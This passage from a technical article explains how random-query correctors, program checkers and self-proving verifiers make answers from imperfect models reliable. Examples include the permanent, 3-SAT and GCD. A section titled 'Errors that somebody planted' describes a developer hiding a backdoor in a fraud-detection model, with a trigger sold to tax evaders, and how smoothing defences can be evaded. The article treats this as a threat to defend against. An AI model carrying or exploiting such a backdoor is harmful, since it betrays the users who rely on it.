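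With extra points, the acceptable error rate no longer has to shrink as the matrices grow. For n = 100 and δ = 5%, plain interpolation needs 101 correct values, and its failure bound of 505% is useless. With 1,001 points, the corrector can handle up to 450 wrong values, and about 50 are expected. Because the number of wrong values is never negative, it can exceed nine times its average at most one time in nine, so an attempt fails at most about 11% of the time, however the errors cluster. Repeating the attempt reduces this failure rate as before.

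The same argument works for any fixed δ below 1/4, given enough points and a large enough prime p. Replacing the random line with a random curve raises the limit to just below 1/2. If p is large, even a program that is right on a small fraction of matrices can be enough, but several polynomials may then fit its answers, so the corrector needs further checks to find the right one.

### Putting the corrector inside the proof

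The prover can pass every question from the verifier through the corrector. For a claim about a 10 × 10 matrix, the verifier asks 384 questions, each about a matrix of size at most 9 × 9. One attempt at a question takes at most 10 calls to the model, so 15 attempts take at most 150, and all the questions together take at most 57,600. If the model's error rate is 1% on uniformly random matrices of each size, the prover answers all the questions correctly at least 98% of the time. Without the corrector, the same model might always fail to prove true claims about certain matrices.

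A user who trusts δ could skip the proof and use the corrected permanent. The proof is useful when the user does not trust δ. If the model is much worse than its developer believes, the corrector may return wrong answers without warning, but the verifier will almost always reject them.

### Checking and testing programs

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the idea of a program checker, which accepts or rejects a program's answer on a particular input and may run the program on other inputs to do so. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, describe the aim of this research as gaining confidence one input at a time, without verifying the whole program. With high probability, the checker should accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and should reject any wrong answer.

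Lund and colleagues get a checker for the permanent from their protocol by running the verifier with the program as the prover. The checker establishes, with high confidence, either that the program's answer for A is correct or that the program gives a wrong answer for some matrix. A trained model almost certainly gives a wrong answer for some matrix, so the second verdict is not much help, and the checker may reject a correct answer for A. This rarely happens if the corrector handles the verifier's questions first.

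The corrector needs a model with a small δ, so δ has to be estimated. One way is to compare the model's answers with correct ones on random inputs, but for large matrices there may be no reliable answers to compare with. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that a second program written for the same task may well contain the same mistake. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed self-testing, which instead checks the program's answers against one another.

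Warmbrand's guide to their work defines a self-tester by two error rates, ε₁ and a larger one, ε₂. The tester passes a program with error rate at most ε₁ and fails a program with error rate at least ε₂, each with probability at least 1 − β for any β the user chooses. If the error rate is between ε₁ and ε₂, it may give either verdict. The tester must also be faster than any correct program for the function, not counting the time the tested program takes to answer. Otherwise the tester could be another program for the same function, with its own bugs.

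Warmbrand's simplest example is a program that computes the remainder when x is divided by R. The tester picks random x₁ and x₂ and checks that the program's outputs for x₁ and x₂ add up, modulo R, to its output for x₁ + x₂. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, so the tester also checks that the output for z + 1 is one more than the output for z. For the product of two numbers modulo R, Warmbrand gives a tester with ε₁ = 1/864 and ε₂ = 1/16. With β = 1%, it runs about 6,900 rounds of the addition test and about 190 rounds of the other test. The matching corrector works for any program with an error rate of at most 1/16 and calls the program four times in each of 56 rounds.

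*Lecture 16* (Sudan and Christiano, 2009) explains how the tester for the permanent works upwards from small matrices. The permanent of a 1 × 1 matrix is its entry, so the tester can check those answers directly. Once it has confirmed that the program has a low error rate for k × k matrices, it picks a random (k + 1) × (k + 1) matrix, expands it into k + 1 minors, uses the corrector to get the permanent of each minor, and combines them. The result is almost certainly the true permanent, and the tester compares the program's answer with it.

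If the program passes on 300 random matrices of a given size, its error rate at that size is unlikely to be 1% or more, because a program with that error rate would pass with probability below 5% (ignoring the corrector's small chance of error). The tester then moves to the next size, without ever needing a trusted source of permanents.

Testing and correcting both assume that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on the earlier questions. Sudan and Christiano point out that a prover in an interactive proof can adapt its answers to the conversation so far. A language model could do the same if it saw all the questions in one conversation. It could even work out A from several of the matrices A + tR. So the corrector should ask the model each question in a separate conversation, with no memory carried over. The interactive proof remains sound without this precaution.

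### Errors that somebody planted

The derivation of the (n + 1)δ bound uses only the fraction of inputs on which P is wrong, so the errors can lie anywhere, including on A, on every matrix similar to A, or on every matrix of zeros and ones. The bound holds even if an attacker with full knowledge of the corrector chooses the errors in advance, as long as the attacker cannot predict R.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to backdoors, hidden behaviours that a malicious developer builds into a model. In one of its examples, a tax authority buys a model that spots fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The developer has built it so that a small change to any return, such as a particular way of writing the address, makes the model pass it, and sells these changes to tax evaders. Earlier work by Goldwasser and others showed that a developer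 can hide some backdoors so well that finding them would require breaking standard cryptography. But a corrector can remove a backdoor without finding it.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence, also queries a model several times and combines the answers, but the queries are all close to the original input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a wrong answer on x* can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x* while barely affecting the model's overall accuracy. Their own method queries points that individually follow the data distribution, so an attacker can corrupt only a small fraction of them while keeping the model accurate.

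Suppose the true function is linear and the inputs are uniform over a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space. To match this distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues sample two points that lie on a line with x* and are each uniform over the region. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at these points to estimate the value at x*, repeat this, and take the median. Adding the model's answers on a random u and on x* − u would be simpler, but the distribution of x* − u depends on x*, and the point may lie outside the region. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

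Errors cause more trouble with real numbers than with remainders, because a real-valued answer can be slightly off and extending the line to x* magnifies the discrepancy. To get within δ of the right value at x*, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. (Here δ is a distance, not an error rate.) If the noise in the true data is harmless, an improved method only needs the model to be within about δ/n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification can be as large as n raised to a power proportional to d, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that this kind of growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

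The user can use a modest number of random examples to check that the model is accurate on average. The user has to assume that the true function is close to linear or to a polynomial of low degree, and that the attacker can't change this. The user doesn't have to assume anything about how the model works.

Protection is possible for a much wider class of functions if the attacker doesn't choose the dangerous input. Suppose an untrusted AI supplies a function f that is supposed to equal g, where g can be any function computed by a circuit of a certain size. A single dangerous input x* is drawn at random, and the user doesn't know it. The user collects the value of g on many random inputs and considers every function of the permitted size that fits them. With high probability, all these functions are close to g, so on most inputs nearly all of them agree with g. Before relying on f(x), the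 user asks the AI to prove that nearly all of them agree with f at x. An interactive proof can establish this because it is a claim about counting. If f(x*) is wrong, the AI will almost certainly be unable to prove the claim at x*.

The user then knows not to rely on f(x*), but still doesn't have the right answer. The method also requires the AI to do an enormous computation and to help again with each new input. It fails if an opponent picks x*, because most of the functions that fit the data could be wrong on the same rare input. The corrector for the permanent works for every input because the permanent is a polynomial.

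### Natural inputs are not uniform inputs

Everything above assumes a low error rate on uniformly random matrices modulo p. But people who want to count job assignments have matrices of zeros and ones, so a developer would naturally train and test a model on those. Modulo the primes that the protocol uses, they make up fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of all 10 × 10 matrices. A model could get a perfect test score by being right on all of them and still be wrong on every other matrix. The corrector would make this model's answers wrong, because it replaces each matrix of zeros and ones with a set of matrices unlike those the model was trained on. Conversely, a model that is wrong on every matrix of zeros and ones but right on 99% of uniformly random matrices would score zero on the developer's test, and the corrector would repair it.

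It is difficult to correct a prover using only queries about matrices of zeros and ones, partly because two different polynomials of degree d may differ on as few as one in 2^d inputs of zeros and ones. Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017) cite this bound in *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, which studies this kind of problem. They note that earlier work had concentrated on variables that range over a whole finite field.

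Take a program that computes the permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix plus the product of its ten diagonal entries. On a random matrix of zeros and ones, the extra term is 0 unless the whole diagonal consists of ones, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024, so the program is right on 99.9% of these matrices. But it computes a polynomial of degree 10, like the permanent, so a corrector that relies only on the degree cannot determine which of the two polynomials the user wants. On uniformly random matrices modulo a large prime, the same program is wrong on almost every matrix, and a test would reveal the error immediately.

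The remedy is to train the model on the distribution that the corrector uses, which is uniform. Uniform matrices are easy to generate, and training on them makes C equal to 1 in the bound from the first section. For small matrices, the trainer can compute the correct answers directly, since the best simple method takes about n·2ⁿ steps. For larger ones, it can combine corrected answers about minors, as the tester does. The trainer doesn't have to guess which matrices users or opponents will ask about, because each of the corrector's queries is uniformly random whatever A is.

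Sudan and Christiano note that the permanent is as hard on random matrices as in the worst case, because the corrector turns a program that works on most uniform matrices into one that works on all matrices. A fast model with a low error rate on large uniform matrices would therefore give a fast randomised way to compute the permanent of any matrix, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. Training on uniform matrices may thus be much harder than training on the matrices that people care about. It may still be feasible for matrices of moderate size, or for a prover with a great deal of computing power, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the task well.

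Most of what people ask language models has no such distribution to train on. The repair adds multiples of a random input to the original input, which can't be done with essays, so human judgement needs a different kind of protection. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also give strong evidence that NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, have no reductions of this type, at least when the corrector chooses all its queries in advance.

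### Finding reductions automatically

For functions with a suitable structure, someone has to find the formula that recovers f(x) from values at random points. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts have done this by hand for over forty years, and presents a system, Bitween, that automates the search. Bitween evaluates a program at random x and r and at combinations such as x + r, x − r and x·r. It then uses linear regression to look for a simple equation connecting the values, rounds the coefficients to fractions, and checks the equation with computer algebra.

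One of its discoveries concerns the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to squeeze any number into the range between 0 and 1. From 15 random samples, Bitween found

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

Erata and colleagues believe this is the first known reduction for the sigmoid. If σ(x) is a probability, its odds are σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = eˣ, which equals e^(x + r)/e^r. The formula converts σ(x + r) and σ(r) to odds, divides the first by the second, and converts the result back to a probability.

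On a benchmark of 80 functions, the regression method found reductions for 43. When Claude Opus 4.1 proposed new kinds of questions and tested them with Bitween's tools, it found reductions for 64. Without the tools, it found reductions for about 51 and returned 172 equations that failed the automatic check, compared with 26 when it had them. For f(x) = e^(x²), Claude with the tools found that f(x)·f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)), which the regression method could not have found with its fixed list of questions.

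Erata and colleagues caution that a reduction may exist even if a search fails to find one. A corrector also needs more than a formula. Their definition of a reduction requires each question to be uniform over the inputs, but their experiments sample numbers between −10 and 10. If x is 9 and r is uniform in that range, 45% of the values of x + r are above 10, where a program tested only within the range may be unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues had to solve the same problem for linear functions.

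The benchmark also consists of functions with known formulas, so it does not show whether the method would work on tasks that need a trained model. Erata and colleagues mention the possibility of learning from related samples that each follow an arbitrary distribution μ, but leave it to future work. If each query in a reduction followed the distribution of natural inputs, a developer could use the ordinary test score as δ.

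## Satisfiability: a problem with no known repair

Nobody knows how to repair a mostly correct program for satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, the way random queries repair one for the permanent.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (a ∨ ¬b ∨ d), which reads "a or not b or d". Each clause has three literals, each of which is a variable or its negation. An assignment sets each variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. The problem is to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. Engineers translate many practical tasks into this form, such as checking circuit designs and drawing up timetables.

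Suppose a developer trains a model to classify random 3-SAT formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. These formulas have a fixed number of variables and clauses, and each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated at random. At about 4.27 clauses per variable, large random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable, and the formulas near that point are the hardest for existing solvers. Suppose the model is right on 99% of them.

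### Finding an assignment with yes-or-no questions

A user who gets a yes will usually want a satisfying assignment as well, and a standard search can find one using only yes-or-no answers. The search sets the first variable to true and simplifies the formula by removing every clause that contains a true literal and deleting the false literals from the rest. It then asks the model whether the result is satisfiable. If the model answers yes, the search keeps the value. Otherwise, it changes the variable to false before moving on to the next one.

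Take the formula with these seven clauses:

(a ∨ b ∨ c), (a ∨ ¬b ∨ d), (a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d), (¬a ∨ b ∨ d), (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c)

| Question | Values set | Clauses that remain | Right answer |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | all seven | yes |
| 2 | a true | (b ∨ d), (b ∨ ¬d), (¬b ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c) | no, so a is false |
| 3 | a false, b true | (d), (¬c ∨ ¬d) | yes |
| 4 | a false, b true, c true | (d), (¬d) | no, so c is false |
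| 5 | a false, b true, c false, d true | none | yes |

Only the first question is a 3-SAT formula of the kind the model has seen. The later questions contain clauses with one or two literals, which random 3-SAT never produces, so no finite C bounds the error rate on them, and the 99% score doesn't indicate how accurate the model is there. In a large formula, the clauses shorten gradually as variables are set. Once coin tosses have set half the variables, about 31% of the clauses still undecided have three literals, 46% have two and 23% have one.

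The developer could pad the short clauses to three literals. For example, (b ∨ d) is equivalent to the pair (b ∨ d ∨ z) and (b ∨ d ∨ ¬z), where z is a new variable. The result is a valid 3-SAT formula, but it doesn't resemble a random one. A random formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses contains on average about 0.2 pairs of clauses that differ in a single sign, while a padded one may contain dozens. Training on the questions that the search produces from random formulas works better, but it doesn't cover a search that starts from a formula encoding a real timetable.

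Some wrong answers do more damage than others. A wrong "no" to question 3 would be harmless, because setting b to false also leads to a satisfying assignment, with c true and d false. After a wrong "yes" to question 2, the search would continue on a formula with no solution and end with an assignment that violates a clause. The user would see that an answer was wrong but not which one.

### Checking a "no"

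Anyone can check an assignment that the search returns, so the model's errors cannot lead a careful user to accept an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable. But if the search answers that a formula is unsatisfiable without giving a proof, the user has nothing to check.

Further questioning can expose a wrong answer of "no", but only if the user asks about the right formulas. A formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two formulas obtained by fixing a variable is satisfiable. So if the user fixes the variables one at a time to match a satisfying assignment and asks about each resulting formula, either two of the model's answers will contradict each other or its last answer will be wrong, which the user can check because every variable then has a value. But to follow this path, the user must find a satisfying assignment among the 2ⁿ ways to set n variables.

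For this reason the search is half a program checker. It confirms a correct yes, but nobody knows how to confirm a correct no using only a program that decides satisfiability. Holenstein and Künzler (2018), in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, call the existence of a full checker a long-standing open question. They also report a result by Mohammad Mahmoody and David Xiao about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on average, and on which much of cryptography depends. If a randomised reduction can base the security of these functions on the hardness of NP-complete problems, then satisfiability has a checker.

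Interactive proofs of unsatisfiability do exist. The technique that Lund and colleagues used for the permanent can also prove that a formula has zero satisfying assignments. However, the honest prover has to count satisfying assignments, and a model that decides satisfiability may be unable to do that.

Conventional solvers support an answer of "unsatisfiable" with a refutation log. When such a solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the cause and adds that clause to the log. In the example, the fourth and fifth clauses imply (¬a ∨ b), the last two imply (¬a ∨ ¬b), and these two new clauses imply (¬a). Those three lines prove that a must be false. For an unsatisfiable formula, the log ends with a clause that has no literals, which no assignment can satisfy. A small separate program can check every line, so the user doesn't have to trust the solver.

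These logs can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers up to 7,825, and the log took up about 200 terabytes. The three lines above use a rule called resolution, which combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. Three years later Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved the same for most random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses to be unsatisfiable. Modern log formats allow further kinds of step, which make the pigeon refutations short, and nobody has proved that any formula needs an exponentially long refutation in these formats. But if any efficiently checkable format gave every unsatisfiable formula a refutation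 of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, and most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

A developer can still get reliable answers by letting the model choose which variable a conventional solver tries next. The solver does the logic and writes the log, so the model's mistakes can only slow the solver down. On some formulas, they may slow it so much that it can't finish in a practical amount of time.

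### A corrector would make every "no" checkable

Repairing the model itself would require a corrector that works for any formula φ. One method is to make many copies of φ, randomly rename the variables in each, swap some of them with their negations, and take a majority vote over the model's answers. This helps if the model is sensitive to names. But every copy has the same structure as φ, like the scrambled graphs in the graph game, so a model that cannot handle that structure will fail on all of them.

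Feigenbaum and Fortnow showed why a more thorough disguise is unlikely to exist. They considered correctors that, like the one for the permanent, use φ and some coin tosses to write down all k questions at once. The distribution of each question depends only on the length of φ, so a single question reveals nothing else about φ. If the answers are right, the corrector decides φ correctly with probability at least 3/4. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem has such a corrector, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

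The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Satisfiability is on the first level because it involves deciding whether there is an assignment that passes a quick check. A second-level problem might be deciding whether White has a move that works against every reply by Black, and a third-level problem adds another move by White. A collapse to the third level would mean that every problem on a higher level is also on the third. Nobody has ruled this out, but most complexity theorists strongly doubt it.

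The proof uses the corrector to certify that formulas are unsatisfiable. Suppose a prover claims that φ is unsatisfiable. The verifier runs the corrector many times with fresh coin tosses and sends the prover all the resulting questions. The prover marks the satisfiable formulas and supplies a satisfying assignment for each one it marks, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To catch such lies, the verifier uses advice fixed beforehand, namely the fraction of satisfiable formulas to expect among the corrector's first questions, among its second questions, and so on. These fractions depend only on the length of φ, so the same advice works for every formula of that length.

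With k = 10 questions per run, the verifier makes 9k³ = 9,000 runs. It accepts the claim only if every run concludes that φ is unsatisfiable and, for each of the ten positions, the number of formulas reported satisfiable is less than 600 below the expected number. If φ is satisfiable, the prover has to lie at least once in practically every run, since repetition can make the corrector's errors negligible. The prover therefore tells about 9,000 lies, and at least one position must contain about 900 of them. It escapes detection only if that position contained about 300 more satisfiable formulas than expected, and the chance of this for any one position is about two in a billion.

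A standard argument replaces the verifier's coin tosses with additional fixed advice. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short certificate that can be checked using one advice string for each formula length. An earlier theorem shows that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

Hardness alone does not prevent repair. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also show that complete problems for several classes above NP have correctors, including the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. One can even reduce satisfiability to random questions by rewriting the formula as a polynomial and using a random line as before. But answering those questions requires evaluating the polynomial at points other than zeros and ones, which is a kind of counting that a satisfiability solver was not designed to do.

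### Letting the questions depend on the formula

A corrector might be able to hide less of φ and ask questions suited to it, provided that they seldom hit the model's errors. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, proved that this freedom doesn't help if the corrector writes all its questions in advance. The hierarchy again collapses to the third level if an NP-complete problem has such a corrector that works with every solver whose error rate is at most 1/nᶜ, for some fixed c. The solver may be for a different problem in NP, and its error rate may be measured on any distribution that an efficient program can sample, which includes random 3-SAT and practically any other training distribution.

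The proof cannot use the old advice, because the fraction of satisfiable formulas among the questions may now depend on φ. Suppose first that no question is more than C times as likely as under the uniform distribution, with C at most polynomial. The verifier can then mix a few of the corrector's questions with many uniformly random ones, in random order. The prover cannot distinguish the two kinds, so it cannot often answer the corrector's questions falsely without also answering random ones falsely. The verifier has the expected fraction of satisfiable formulas among the random questions, so it can detect when the prover reports too few of them as satisfiable.

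Some questions may be far more likely than that. But at most a fraction 1/C of all inputs can be more than C times as likely as under the uniform distribution, because probabilities add up to 1. A solver with a low error rate could be wrong on all these inputs, and the corrector has to work with that solver too. So the verifier answers no to all of them. It must still establish which questions are overrepresented, and Bogdanov and Trevisan use further interactive proofs for that.

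Both theorems concern correctors that work for formulas of every length and for every solver with a low enough error rate, so they do not rule out a method that helps one particular model on timetables with 200 variables.

### What the theorems leave open

The survey *Average-Case Complexity* points out two remaining possibilities. A corrector might base later questions on earlier answers, or it might use the solver's code.

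The search for a satisfying assignment already chooses its questions based on earlier answers. One early lie therefore changes the questions that follow, and these may include extra satisfiable formulas that make up for lies elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could extend their theorem only to correctors whose number of rounds is proportional to log n. In their analysis, the number of runs that the prover can spoil doubles with each round. With ten rounds, the verifier would need about 170 million runs instead of 9,000, and each further round multiplies the number by more than four. Holenstein and Künzler describe the general adaptive case as an important open question.

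Some problems in NP do have worst-case to average-case reductions. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists discrete logarithms and certain lattice problems as examples, and several of the lattice reductions are adaptive. But Holenstein and Künzler note that the worst-case problem in the lattice reductions lies in both NP and coNP. Its "no" answers therefore have short certificates, so it is probably not NP-complete.

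In 2007, Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma showed that if NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, then for every efficient solver there is an easily sampled distribution on which it is often wrong. Their method uses the solver's code to make it search for its own mistakes. The statement "There is a satisfiable formula of length n on which this solver's search fails" can itself be written as a formula. Running the search on it either produces a formula that defeats the solver or fails on a satisfiable formula, which is also a mistake. A developer could in principle train on such cases. But the formula has to describe the solver's entire computation, which for a large neural network would take billions of clauses, and the retrained solver would have a new hard distribution. KataGo's developers ran into a similar regress with cyclic attacks.

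A reduction can also require more of the solver than a low error rate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) reduces an NP-hard problem to a learning task, and it avoids a related barrier because its reduction works only for learners that see a limited number of examples.

The strongest positive result assumes far more than one good model. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, under every distribution that is easy to sample, then all of them have worst-case algorithms running in time 2^O(n/log n) on inputs of length n. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies what it would take to improve this to polynomial time. All known proofs of Hirahara's theorem estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps. The paper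 shows that the improvement is equivalent to sharpening a rough version of this estimate. The rough version allows the time limit to grow from t to a power of t, while the sharp one lets it grow only by a polynomial in the length of the string. The paper also proves that no argument can close this gap if it would still work when every program had access to the same arbitrary oracle, which rules out many of the field's usual methods.

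### The refutations of October 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(εn) for some fixed ε > 0. The strong version held that ε approaches 1 as clauses get longer. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula with clauses of any fixed length in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n).

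The collapse theorems still hold because they don't rely on either hypothesis. They show that a corrector would give every unsatisfiable formula a polynomial-length certificate. The new algorithms don't provide such certificates because they take much more than polynomial time. The polynomial hierarchy may be infinite whether 3-SAT takes 2^(εn) steps or slightly fewer.

The new algorithms also do not make Hirahara's theorem redundant. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) uses them to show that any problem whose solutions a machine can guess and check in t steps has a deterministic algorithm running in time 2^O(t log log t/√log t). Even when t is proportional to the input length, this is slower than Hirahara's bound.

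The algorithms are also not a practical substitute for a learned solver. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The refutations did undermine other work, on polynomial-time problems that seem to have no algorithm faster than the obvious one. In the k-orthogonal-vectors problem, or k-OV, the task is to pick one vector from each of k lists of n zero-one vectors so that in every coordinate at least one of the chosen vectors has a zero. Trying all combinations takes about nᵏ steps. The k-OV conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(k−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0, even when the number of coordinates is a modest multiple of log n.

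In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan turned the problem into a polynomial that counts the valid choices modulo a prime. For vectors with d coordinates, the polynomial has degree kd, so its value at any input can be computed from its values at kd + 1 other points on a random line through that input, as with the permanent. A program that quickly evaluates the polynomial on most random inputs would therefore give a fast algorithm for k-OV on every input. The reduction is still correct, but the conclusion that the polynomial is hard on average depends on the k-OV conjecture, and the main reason to believe that conjecture was the strong hypothesis.

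In *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, Chukhin (2026) notes that the conjecture remains open, since the known reductions do not turn a faster satisfiability algorithm into a faster k-OV algorithm. Chukhin also proves a version of it outright for constant-depth circuits, with somewhat longer vectors. Ball and colleagues had built a similar polynomial on 3SUM, which asks whether three of n integers add up to zero. That polynomial is in a weaker position because Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM conjecture in the same month, with an algorithm that takes time O(n^1.9992) instead of about n².

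*Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) uses a separate assumption for non-uniform algorithms, which may use a different program for each input length. Hardness against these algorithms rests on a non-uniform k-OV conjecture, which used to follow from a non-uniform version of the strong hypothesis. That version is false too, because an algorithm that uses one program for all lengths also counts as non-uniform.

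Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on a hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm running in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. Many lower bounds for NP-hard problems still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. But it cannot replace the strong hypothesis as support for the hardness of k-OV, because a faster k-OV algorithm would imply only a satisfiability algorithm running in something like 2^(0.99n), which the 1990 hypothesis allows.

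Some reductions need no hypothesis because they make no claim about hardness. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) treats a program that preprocesses a matrix A over a finite field and must then quickly multiply it by any given vector v. To correct the program, one picks a random matrix X and subtracts the answer for X from the answer for A + X, which leaves Av. Combined with a test that recognises wrong products, this works even if the program is right only 1% of the time. It takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, multiplied by a factor that depends on how reliable the result has to be.

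## The greatest common divisor: a model trained to prove its answers

A corrector needs a problem with a convenient structure, which satisfiability does not seem to have. In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Amit and colleagues train a model to prove its answers to a fixed verifier instead of correcting its errors. Their test problem is finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both.

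A self-proving model takes an input x drawn from μ, outputs an answer y, and then responds to the verifier's queries about y. Its verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the model is β-self-proving if that probability is at least β. The verifier's soundness holds for every x, including inputs that μ never produces. So the worst-case guarantee depends only on the verifier, a hand-written program that people can analyse, and the trained network needs only an average-case guarantee over μ.

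A β-self-proving model is right on at least a fraction β − s of inputs from μ. To see why, split the accepted answers into right and wrong ones:

β ≤ Pr[V accepts] = Pr[V accepts and y is right] + Pr[V accepts and y is wrong]

The first term is at most the probability that y is right. The second is at most s, because a wrong answer passes with probability at most s on any x. Therefore Pr[y is right] ≥ β − s. The converse fails because a model could be right every time without ever producing a valid proof.

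The developer can estimate verifiability without knowing the correct answers, by drawing inputs from μ and counting how often the verifier accepts. If s is small, the estimate also gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy.

If the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask again, but each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. After k attempts on an input that the model always gets wrong, the chance that the verifier has accepted a wrong answer is at most ks. With s = 1/2²³, this bound is about one in 8,400 after a thousand attempts.

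### A proof for 84 and 30

The proof system for the GCD uses Bézout's identity. For any two positive integers x₀ and x₁, there are integers z₀ and z₁ such that z₀x₀ + z₁x₁ equals their GCD. The prover claims that the GCD is y and sends z₀ and z₁ as the proof. The verifier accepts if y is positive, y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, and y divides both x₀ and x₁.

The GCD of 84 and 30 is 6. The table shows an honest proof and two attempts to pass off a wrong answer.

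| Claimed GCD | Coefficients sent | Sum | Divides 84? | Divides 30? | Verdict |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 and 3 | −84 + 90 = 6 | yes, 14 times | yes, 5 times | accept |
| 12 | −2 and 6 | −168 + 180 = 12 | yes, 7 times | no, remainder 6 | reject |
| 3 | −1 and 3 | −84 + 90 = 6, not 3 | yes, 28 times | yes, 10 times | reject |

No other coefficients would make the claim of 3 pass. Both 84 and 30 are multiples of 6, so z₀·84 + z₁·30 is a multiple of 6 for any integers z₀ and z₁. In general, if the equation holds, y is a multiple of the true GCD and cannot be smaller than it. If y also passes the two division checks, it is a common divisor and cannot be larger than the GCD. Only the true GCD passes all the checks, so s = 0. A β-self-proving model for this verifier is therefore right on at least a fraction β of inputs.

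The verifier does two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute a GCD, can take nearly 20 divisions for numbers up to 10,000. Computing GCDs of numbers this size doesn't require a neural network, but it lets researchers test the training methods with little compute.

### Training on recorded proofs

The first method, Transcript Learning, needs a program that can act as the honest prover. For the GCD, this is an extended version of Euclid's algorithm that also finds the coefficients.

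The trainer draws x from μ, runs this program against the verifier, and records the transcript, which consists of the answer y followed by each query and reply. The model then reads x and the transcript. For each token the prover wrote, the trainer computes the probability α that the model would produce that token, given everything before it. The model does not have to predict the verifier's queries, which are only context. The trainer then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the recorded answer and replies more likely, and moves on to the next transcript.

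If the model faces the recorded queries, it reproduces the whole transcript with a probability equal to the product of the α's. The average of this product over inputs and transcripts is called the agreement. Because the gradient of a product equals the product times the sum of the gradients of the logarithms, each update moves the parameters by

(product of the α's) × (sum of the gradients of log α)

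times a small step size, which on average is the direction that increases agreement fastest. The verifier accepts every recorded transcript, so verifiability is at least as high as agreement. It can be higher, because most claims have several proofs. For 84 and 30, the coefficients 4 and −11 also give 6.

Amit and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this method reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε. The number of samples it needs grows with C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens in a proof, so doubling the proof length quadruples the number of samples. One condition is that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, which means training can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the experiment would work.

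### Training on the verifier's verdicts

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs neither recorded proofs nor correct answers. The trainer draws x from μ, and the model gives an answer. The trainer then runs the verifier's program, which draws each query based on the conversation so far, and the model replies to each one until the verifier accepts or rejects. If the verifier accepts, the trainer updates the parameters to make everything the model wrote in that conversation more likely. Otherwise, the parameters stay the same.

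On average, this moves the parameters in the direction that increases verifiability itself. Verifiability is the sum of the probabilities of all accepting conversations, and the gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. Sampling conversations from the model supplies the factor p.

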